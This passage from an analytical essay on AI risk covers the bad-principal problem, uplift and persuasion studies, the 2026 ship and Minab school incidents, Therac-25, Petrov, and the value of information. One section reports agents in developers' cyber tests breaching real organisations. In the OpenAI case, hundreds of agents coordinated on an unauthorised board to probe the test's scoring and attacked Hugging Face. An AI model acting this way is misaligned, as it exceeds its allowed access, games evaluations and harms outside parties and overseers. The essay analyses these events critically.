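Making AI more reliable doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call it the *bad principal problem*. A principal is the person or organisation that someone else acts for. Better alignment helps a principal who wants to misuse an AI system, partly because the system becomes less likely to fail in ways that would hurt them. For example, a dictator might hesitate to rely on surveillance software he couldn't trust, and making the software trustworthy would remove that reason to hesitate.

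The problem doesn't arise in the same way for most users of commercial chatbots. Guest and colleagues define alignment as doing what the developer intended, and most developers intend their systems to refuse certain requests, so a better-aligned system will refuse malicious users more reliably. But this protection depends on who controls the model. In 2023, anyone with a copy of a language model's parameters could largely remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

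Guest and colleagues note that misuse could reasonably include cases in which the principal is trying to act ethically and legally but is mistaken about how. A housing minister who believes that a harsh policy helps tenants could use reliable AI to enforce it in every town, whereas human officials might have quietly made exceptions.

Self-interest can also lead a developer to release AI that is too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer £10 million and benefit society, including the developer, by £20 million. A disaster would cost the developer £50 million and society £1 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent. Guest and colleagues call the range between such limits a *dangerous valley*. Safety work that lowers the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 per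 cent could leave society worse off, because the developer would release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Lowering the chance further, to below 2 per cent, would remove the conflict.

Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very beneficial overall, if its supporters deal with these problems. They recommend limiting the number of actors who can release dangerous systems on their own, which would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. But they acknowledge that restricting access can concentrate power. If only one company or government has powerful AI, the public has to rely on its judgement and good will. Wide access avoids this, but exposes the public to the worst of thousands of users unless defences can stop them. Limits on access therefore make most sense where a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with pathogens.

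### A trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much more a person can accomplish with AI than without it. The largest public trial of uplift in laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found less of it than specialists had expected. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

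The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

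The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. With more time, some of those using AI might have finished.

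The models' errors may have limited the uplift. In the task that required genetic design, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, and the novices couldn't tell. They ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. If the novices had been terrorists, the models' errors would have protected the public, but a more accurate model would remove this accidental protection.

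Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show work that is hard to describe. Those with AI thought it was less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Those who used it more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse.

A malicious person could face larger or smaller obstacles than the participants in the trial did. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which a malicious person would have to obtain without attracting attention, and the participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and trained scientists might get much more from it because they can recognise a wrong answer. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues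 mention newer systems that make fewer errors in biological work. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Persuasion

AI has given people much more leverage in persuasion, which requires no laboratory skills. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people in writing. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters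 did.

Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI's replies averaged 294 words, came almost at once, and most likely included many more facts. When the researchers made AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had returned for further coaching. Without those limits, it beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

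AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. This matters because people can say they agree with something without being willing to act on it.

All these conversations were written, and the participants had agreed to take part. The typical policy discussion lasted 14 minutes, but many voters would close a political message within seconds. Participants rated their agreement right afterward, so the ratings don't show how long the effect lasted.

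The number of people a persuader can reach may matter more than the persuader's skill. In a working day, a debater could hold about thirty 14-minute conversations. One person with enough computing power could run 30,000 AI conversations at once. Even if each of these moved people by only 4.7 points, as ordinary members of the public did in the first experiment, the total effect would be hundreds of times greater than the debater's. In an election, both sides could do this and partly cancel each other out, but a pensioner talking to a fraudster usually hears from only one side.

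### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new capability changes society only after people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or professional bodies demand evidence. That would give institutions time to adapt.

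They also argue that the best defences against misuse often lie outside the AI model. A model that writes a polite email can't detect whether the sender is a bank or a fraudster, but email filters, browser warnings and bank controls can still stop the fraud, even if the email is well written. In the formula for successful attempts, AI may increase *s* and *k* while other defences keep *b* low. The biology trial fits their view, since fluent advice did little to help novices who couldn't carry it out or recognise its errors.

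Their argument is weaker when applied to people who ignore the rules. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but a criminal can start using it on the day of its release. Slow adoption could even help the criminal if the hospital's security staff are also waiting for approval. It also doesn't protect the public from disasters that require only one successful attempt, such as an attack with Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons.

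Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that criminals also need money, materials and accomplices, and that AI doesn't remove all of these obstacles at once. This is a good answer for physical attacks but a weaker one for persuasion and software, where a computer carries out nearly every step. Adoption can also be fast when users don't have to change anything. Just 34 days after Sumner merged his new code, Anthropic released a version of its coding tool that ran on it, and he says barely anyone noticed. His extensive tests help explain why the change was so easy, and few hospitals or courts could test a new system as quickly.

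The same tools also help people defend software. Since the rewrite, Sumner's team has run automatic tests around the clock on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When a test finds a fault, Claude proposes a repair and a person reviews it. This process had produced about 15 repairs by July 2026. An attacker could search for the same faults with similar tools, but the developers can start before they release a version. The attacker then has to find a fault they missed and use it before users install the repair.

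## What do real incidents show?

Real incidents confirm that human and machine faults can combine to do serious harm, and that one person's doubt can sometimes prevent it. We can't learn from them how often either happens. The researchers who tested automation bias knew which advice was wrong because they had planted the errors. After an incident, investigators have to work out what went wrong from incomplete records and the accounts of people who may want to shift the blame.

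### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, and Ynetnews gives a detailed summary. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

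Armed American personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A cautious officer might have questioned the claim when it was a chatbot's answer on the analyst's screen. Putting it in the standard format added no evidence, but it made the claim look as if a professional had already checked it and hid the best reason to doubt it, which was that it came from a chatbot.

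Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, found the story all too believable. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), she said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from or to mention how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. Her point also implies that a careless analyst could have misread the manifest without a chatbot.

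The evidence for all this is thin. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. It may not matter much whether the tool was commercial or the government's own, because a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* said the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

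Nobody has explained publicly why the officials took a closer look. They may have been following a rule that intelligence must be traced to its origin before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. But if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report could get through. US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it, and one source said that this was not the only such error. Both statements make luck a more likely explanation, but they don't prove it.

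### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports a higher figure from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) treats the number of munitions and the full list of the dead as still unknown.

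The best-established fact about the cause is that the Americans' information was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Other people can inspect such images, so this finding doesn't depend on anonymous officials.

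Some American analysts had noticed the changes. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg, says they recorded them in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. That database kept listing the site as a Guard facility. According to Aydogan's summary, CNN's sources say a separate surveillance tool also detected changes to the compound, but this finding never reached the main database either. Before the war, analysts updated their records of mobile and more threatening sites first and did not update every fixed site.

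Reports differ on how old the information was. CNN's sources said much of it was more than ten years old. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The officials may have had a worse image, or looked at this one without recognising a school.

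Several safeguards should have caught the mistake. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts to recheck old information, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Commanders could also have requested additional vetting of the target. The Decoder reports that it is not publicly known whether they did, and that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

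If five safeguards each missed an outdated target 30 per cent of the time and failed independently, all five would miss only about one such target in 400. But these safeguards shared causes of failure. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the old record, and haste made people less likely to use any of the checks. Because their errors were so closely correlated, the five safeguards might have protected a school little better than one would.

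American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a careful search for schools and clinics takes two hours per target, ten people would need 25 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets. The orders of late February left no time for that. But the Minab compound had been in the database for years, so a fully staffed team could have checked it long before then.

### The dispute over the Maven system

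Journalists and officials disagree about how much AI contributed. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and drew up possible attack plans. Large language models, including Claude, scan and summarise documents for the system.

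In March, the journalist Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign attributed the mistake to people. The compound had probably come from a list of targets that the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. According to Futurism, other officials told The New York Times that bombing the school was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target.

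In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry gave Bloomberg an account that put more weight on AI, summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some staff at Central Command had relied heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Target preparation had fallen from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said these features had already found some anomalies.

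These accounts are compatible. People supplied the false classification, and some of them may then have trusted software to catch it, which would be automation bias. The new features suggest that Albergotti was right that software could catch such mistakes, but they don't show that anyone had reason to expect this of Maven in February.

The alerts that CNN described make it harder to tell whether commanders trusted the software too much, by waiting for a warning that never came, or too little, by dismissing a correct one. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself, so both errors may have happened, in different offices or with different programs. Better warnings would help staff who depend on them, but commanders who dismiss warnings need more time, or a colleague with the authority to stop the strike.

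It is even debatable whether the machine made an error. If Maven showed the school as a military site, its output was false, but that output came from what people had recorded. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final decision on what to strike.

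The clearest official finding comes from a fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations, which found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report isn't binding. It concerns responsibility under international law and does not resolve the dispute about Maven.

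The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In May, Cooper told Congress that the full investigation was nearly finished (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). According to KEYT, members of Congress have said that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has kept it since. By October, senior officials planned to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections, while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

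### Tests that reached real systems

AI developers test whether their *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can break into computers. These tests are supposed to affect only computers set up for the purpose, but in 2026, agents from two leading developers got into other people's systems during such tests.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that one model's malicious software had run on 15 systems.

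In a second, larger case, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

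Both developers made a human mistake by relying on barriers that didn't hold. How far the agents erred is less clear. An agent in a hacking test is told to attack something, so one that attacks a real company may partly be following its instructions, in a place its developers should have closed off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further, because nobody had asked them to investigate the scoring or coordinate with one another. Their case closely fits the definition of compounding, because the harm required both a faulty barrier and agents that strayed from their task.

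The 500 agents that took no part did not prevent the attack. In the many-hands argument, one soldier's refusal can stop a plot that needs him, but these attackers evidently didn't need the other agents. People at the two companies were slow to understand what had happened. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI later paused some of its training, too late to prevent the damage.

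### Therac-25 and Petrov

These failures are older than modern AI. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used from 1982, depended on an operator to confirm its actions. The engineer Mikey Dickerson writes in Military Times that it often stopped and displayed an obscure error message, and the operator could press the P key to proceed. The messages seldom meant anything important, so operators got used to pressing P, in some places dozens or hundreds of times a day. Hidden software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient another overdose each time.

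The operators' habit was reasonable on the evidence they had. Suppose a machine stopped 50 times a day for 200 days and only one of those stops signalled a real danger. Pressing P would have been right 9,999 times out of 10,000. An operator learns to treat the message as meaningless, so her confirmation adds almost no safety. In the formula for a person checking a machine, her value of *a* would be close to 1, however careful she was in the rest of her work.

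Other people had better opportunities to notice the pattern, but they trusted the machine. Hospitals dismissed the possibility that it had caused the burns, and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. Dickerson concludes that giving a person no job except approving what a machine does is a design failure rather than a safeguard. That seems right about the Therac-25 but too broad as a general rule, because requiring a person's approval may have prevented a nuclear war in 1983.

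Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the Soviet Union when a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged the alarm to be false and decided not to report it as an attack. He explained in later interviews that a real first strike would hardly have used so few missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Petrov therefore had reasons to doubt the machine that did not come from the machine itself, whereas a Therac-25 operator had only an obscure message to go on while the patient was in another room.

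Petrov in 1983 and the commanders in the Minab case in 2026 both overruled a computer's warning. Petrov's decision helped prevent a nuclear war, but the commanders' decision removed an obstacle to the attack that destroyed the school. A habit of overruling machines would have been right only in the first case. A better habit would be to demand more evidence for whichever choice is harder to undo, unless waiting is itself very dangerous.

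Petrov's case also doesn't show that human judgement is generally safe. If the launch had been real, the same doubt would have lost his superiors minutes they thought they needed. Keating contrasts him with the officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship. They were also humans with the final decision, which people find reassuring when the human is someone like Petrov, but nothing in the report they were acting on gave them reason to doubt it.

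| Case | Human flaw | Machine error | How they joined | What stopped the harm, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | An analyst passed on an unverified answer | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | AI put the claim into an official format | Officials looked again, with aircraft already in the air |
| Minab, 2026 | Staff left records out of date and planned in haste | Disputed: software may have repeated the old record | Some staff expected the software to notice stale data | Alerts, earlier notes and reviews all failed |
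| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Staff misconfigured the tests | Models attacked real organisations | The tests gave the models access to outside systems | The barriers failed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI relied on isolation that did not hold | Agents coordinated and pursued the scoring system | The agents acted together outside the test | The barriers failed, and OpenAI traced the attack a week later |
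| Therac-25, 1980s | Operators confirmed by habit, and the manufacturer denied the danger | Faulty software gave overdoses | Constant trivial messages had taught operators to proceed | Only a long investigation found the faults |
| Petrov, 1983 | Cold War tension made an attack believable | A warning system reported a launch that had not happened | They did not, because Petrov doubted the alarm | One officer's judgement |

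### Missing numbers and contested blame

None of these cases comes with a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose the report on the Chinese ship was the only seriously false one among the AI-assisted reports that analysts wrote that spring. To calculate the error rate, we would still need to know whether they wrote a thousand reports or a million. We would also need the rate for reports that analysts write without AI. In 1999, before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show where the embassy was.

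Error rates sometimes become public. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify supposed members of Hamas. According to that reporting, Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time, and the staff who reviewed its decisions often served as a "rubber stamp". If they approved everything, their review did not lower the error rate. But the figure doesn't show whether officers would have made fewer mistakes or approved fewer attacks without Lavender.

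Near misses are likely to stay hidden. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN months later. If officials had found the mistake while the report was still on a desk, those people might have had nothing to tell. Successes get even less attention. Maven's new features reportedly found anomalies, and finding them may have saved lives, but nobody has published a list. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms linked to AI, has entries for both Minab and the ship. Such a database can show how systems fail, but it doesn't record successes, such as software removing a school from a target list.

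Dramatic cases also attract more attention than their number justifies. Albergotti compares the argument over Minab to the one over self-driving cars. A single accident ended Uber's self-driving programme even though, in his view, such cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. He acknowledges that automation could make strikes more numerous as well as more accurate, and so lead to deadly errors on a large scale.

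Who gets blamed for a failure is a poor guide to what caused it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described one reason in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. The Therac-25 operators were in that position each time they pressed P. The analyst who used the chatbot may have been too, if the command had handed out the tool without rules for checking its answers.

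People can also blame AI for their own decisions. A commander who set aside a warning may prefer to say that the staff relied too much on AI, and a government that cut its civilian-protection team may find it convenient to blame the software. Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the data. Most of the officials who described the Minab inquiry did so anonymously, so it is hard for readers to judge what they stood to gain.

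Testing the compounding argument requires knowing what would have happened with only one of the faults. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school, so correct records would probably have saved it. Nobody has shown that it would also have survived if Central Command had planned the strikes without Maven. The compound was already in the database, so it might still have been hit. The ship incident fits the argument better, since either a correct answer from the chatbot or a more careful analyst would have prevented the false report, but the evidence for it comes from four unnamed people.

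## Can more knowledge or power leave people worse off?

Accurate information can leave people worse off even when it is free, so more knowledge may not be the remedy it appears to be after incidents like the Minab strike and the false report about the Chinese ship. A powerful machine can also leave people worse off, even when it does exactly what they ask. Both results hold only under certain conditions and are narrower than what some critics of progress claim.

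### The attack on "more is better"

*The Knowledge Explosion* (Jake, 2018), an essay on the discussion site The Philosophy Forum, argued that modern civilisation has an outdated attitude to knowledge. Jake compared knowledge to food. For most of history people lived close to starvation, so it made sense to eat whatever they could get. Where food is plentiful, obesity now kills more people than hunger does, and people have to choose what to eat and how much. Jake thinks knowledge has reached the same point.

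Jake's main worry is scale. People have always made progress by making mistakes, clearing up and trying again. They could do this even after the Second World War, because conventional explosives aren't powerful enough to end civilisation. Nuclear weapons may be powerful enough, so governments must manage them successfully "every single day forever". Jake expects new knowledge to produce more powers this large, faster and faster, while human maturity hardly changes. He says nobody gives a child a machine gun to play with, yet adults assume they can handle any amount of power.

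Doug, a reader and academic philosopher, replied that the essay was about technology rather than knowledge. He argued that nobody is in danger from the next digit of pi, or from learning how other animals experience the world. Jake answered that mathematics looks harmless by itself but helped make nuclear weapons possible. That is true, but mathematics also helped make nearly all other modern technology possible, so its role in nuclear weapons is a poor reason to restrict it.

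Another reader, ChatteringMonkey, objected that only some knowledge is dangerous. He thought it would be enough to identify and restrict the risky research, though he admitted that people often can't tell in advance where a discovery will lead. He also doubted that attitudes to knowledge were the cause, arguing that governments pay for risky research because they expect their rivals to do it anyway. Jake accepted this point and suggested that his real target might be a "more is better" attitude to power, which is close to Russell's view.

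Doug's most important reply was that knowledge also removes dangers. He said people need to know what is warming the climate and how to slow it, and they might behave better if they knew more about moral education. Jake didn't deny this. He said he wanted more knowledge "in a particular direction" and had no wish to return to the eighth century. So they disagreed mainly about whether people will learn to control a new power before it ruins them.

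The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Doug. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the science writer Horgan that all evils, including war, come from a lack of knowledge, that reason and science can supply it, and that only the laws of physics set a final limit. But he worried most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, and about the lack of any plan to defend against them.

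Antibiotics are a hard case for Deutsch's principle. As a third reader on the forum pointed out, Alexander Fleming warned in his Nobel Prize speech that bacteria would become resistant to penicillin, and that people could delay this by taking enough of it for long enough. Companies fed antibiotics to livestock anyway, doctors prescribed them for viruses, and patients stopped taking them as soon as they felt better. Deutsch could reply that people still didn't know how to get millions of others to use antibiotics properly. That may be right, but if every failure is blamed on missing knowledge, no failure could be evidence against the principle.

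The principle also doesn't guarantee that people will gain the missing knowledge in time. Deutsch says progress comes only through piecemeal, tentative improvements. Jake thinks this method will stop working once a single failure can end civilisation.

### Managing a danger for ever

A 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century and more than 99 per cent over 500 years. Any constant risk makes disaster nearly certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. At a risk of one in a million a year, it would take almost 700,000 years for the chance of disaster to reach 50 per cent.

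The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and declines a little each year, so that it halves every decade. The chance that the disaster ever happens is then about 14 per cent, however long people wait. (It was 18 per cent in the earlier example because there the risk fell only once every ten years.) People can therefore limit the total risk without managing the danger perfectly, as long as they keep getting better at it.

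But they have to get better fast enough. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The annual risk roughly halves over a century, but the chance that a disaster has happened reaches 50 per cent after 99 years and 90 per cent after 891, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

New dangers can also arrive while people are still learning to manage the old ones. If ten inventions each carry an independent 14 per cent chance of ever causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 78 per cent. If each new invention starts out half as risky as the one before, the chance of at least one disaster never exceeds about 26 per cent, however many inventions there are. Jake's pessimism therefore depends on his claims, made without evidence, that people won't quickly reduce the risk from each power and that later powers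 won't be safer from the start.

He also treated a mistake made with a vast power as if it were a disaster. He quoted a New Yorker account of the night of 3 June 1980, when American computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. The president's national security adviser was about to recommend a counterattack when he learned that it was a false alarm. An investigation later traced it to a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. This was frightening, but people caught the error before anyone fired a missile. But the long peace since then doesn't show that the risk of nuclear war is falling. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

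By the same mathematics, halting all research could be very dangerous. It would leave the existing weapons in place and might stop people from finding ways to make them safer, so the risk would stay constant forever. The best case for Jake's position is therefore that people should slow down the inventions that create such dangers and speed up the ones that reduce them, if they can tell which is which.

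Jake went on to argue that benefits a thousand times larger than the harms would count for nothing if the harm were the end of civilisation. He did not account for how likely that end is. At a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent, civilisation lasts 100 years on average. Suppose an invention makes every year 10 per cent better but raises the risk to 1.1 per cent. The average falls to 91 years, each worth 1.1 of the old ones, so the expected total is unchanged. The same added risk does more harm in a safer world. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 per cent, the invention would raise it to 0.2 per cent and cut the expected total from 1,000 of the old years to the equivalent of 550.

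### Why free information should never hurt

The dangers discussed so far come from what people do with knowledge. Economists ask more narrowly whether receiving accurate information can in itself leave someone worse off. It cannot for a single person who reasons perfectly.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the boiler in a council block is faulty. Replacing it costs £3,000, and leaving a faulty one leads to a flood that costs £10,000. Without more information, the housing officer should leave the boiler alone, at an expected cost of £2,000. An engineer then offers her a free test that is right 90 per cent of the time. If she replaces the boiler whenever the test finds a fault, her expected cost falls to £980.

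A worse report can still be useful. If a clerk reverses one result in four at random, the reported result is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the officer's expected cost is £1,740. The clerk's version is a *garbling* of the original, meaning that someone could produce it by adding random noise to the original, without looking at the boiler again. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that report B is a garbling of report A exactly when every rational person, whatever her aims and whatever decision she faces, does at least as well with A as with B. Having no report is a garbling of every report, so free information never makes a rational person's expected result worse. At worst she can ignore it, as the officer should if the test is right only 60 per cent of the time.

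This is a strong result, but it assumes that the officer weighs evidence correctly, that she can take it in without effort, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what she can learn.

### Imperfect reasoning and limited attention

Suppose the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the officer believes it is never wrong. She replaces the boiler whenever the test finds a fault and leaves it alone otherwise. Her expected cost is £2,120, £120 more than without the test. She thinks she has done well because she calculates that the cost has fallen to £1,320.

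*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) studies people who distort their beliefs systematically, so that the same evidence always misleads them in the same way. It shows that Bayes' law, the correct formula for updating probabilities, is the only rule such people could follow that guarantees more information never hurts and always helps in some decision. Under some other rules, information can still look valuable, but only when people judge it by their own distorted beliefs. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) similarly finds that once people depart from Bayes' law, a less garbled report is generally no longer more useful. The only exceptions are rules that amount to Bayes' law in another form.

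Nobody reasons perfectly, so Blackwell's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to anyone. But this doesn't mean that information usually harms people, since the proof only requires that it would harm them in one decision, perhaps an odd one. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, people over-trusted a chatbot that was wrong half the time and still got slightly more answers right than people without it. In practice, whether information helps depends on how badly people reason and how good the information is.

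People who reason correctly can still miss the information they need. Suppose the officer receives ten reports, has time to read one, and can't tell from the covers which one concerns the boiler. Nine times out of ten she will pick the wrong one and decide as if there had been no test. Her expected cost rises from £980 to about £1,900, although every report is accurate and free. She could safely ignore the nine useless reports if she knew which they were, but she doesn't have time to find out. The operators of the Therac-25 had a similar problem with its constant trivial messages. A summary from an AI system might solve the officer's problem, as long as it included the boiler report.

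### When other people know what you know

When several people are involved, even a perfect reasoner can be worse off with more information. Suppose two bakers are each about to open a shop in the same town. If both open small shops, each earns 2. If one opens a large shop and the other a small one, the large shop earns 3 and the small one earns 1. If both open large shops, neither earns anything. When neither can see the other's choice and they reason alike, each opens a large shop half the time and earns 1.5 on average. Now suppose the second baker sees the first one's decision before making her own. The first baker opens a large shop, because he knows that she will see it and settle for a small one. She then earns 1, less than the 1.5 she averaged when she couldn't see his choice.

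Ignoring the information wouldn't help her unless the first baker believed she had ignored it. Blackwell's guarantee fails here because the information changes what he does before she can ignore it.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) proves that in almost any game, some small change that gives a player more information would leave that player worse off, unless the rules limit which changes are possible. The result doesn't show that such changes are large, or frequent in practice.

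Being able to get more information can leave everyone worse off. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) gives an example in which one player can find out the other's move. The other player therefore always chooses a safe option, and both end up with nothing, though both would have gained if the first player had been unable to look. Something similar could happen if the police could read medical records. Patients who used illegal drugs would stop telling their doctors about it, so the police would learn nothing and the patients would get worse treatment.

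Better information can be harmful even when it isn't about other people. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes a contest between two teams in which better information about an outside condition, like the weather, leaves every player worse off.

### The Hirshleifer effect

Two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain this year and the other none, and each is equally likely to get the harvest. Each values grain at the square root of the number of sacks, so the first sacks matter much more than the last. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 sacks, worth √50, or about 7.07.

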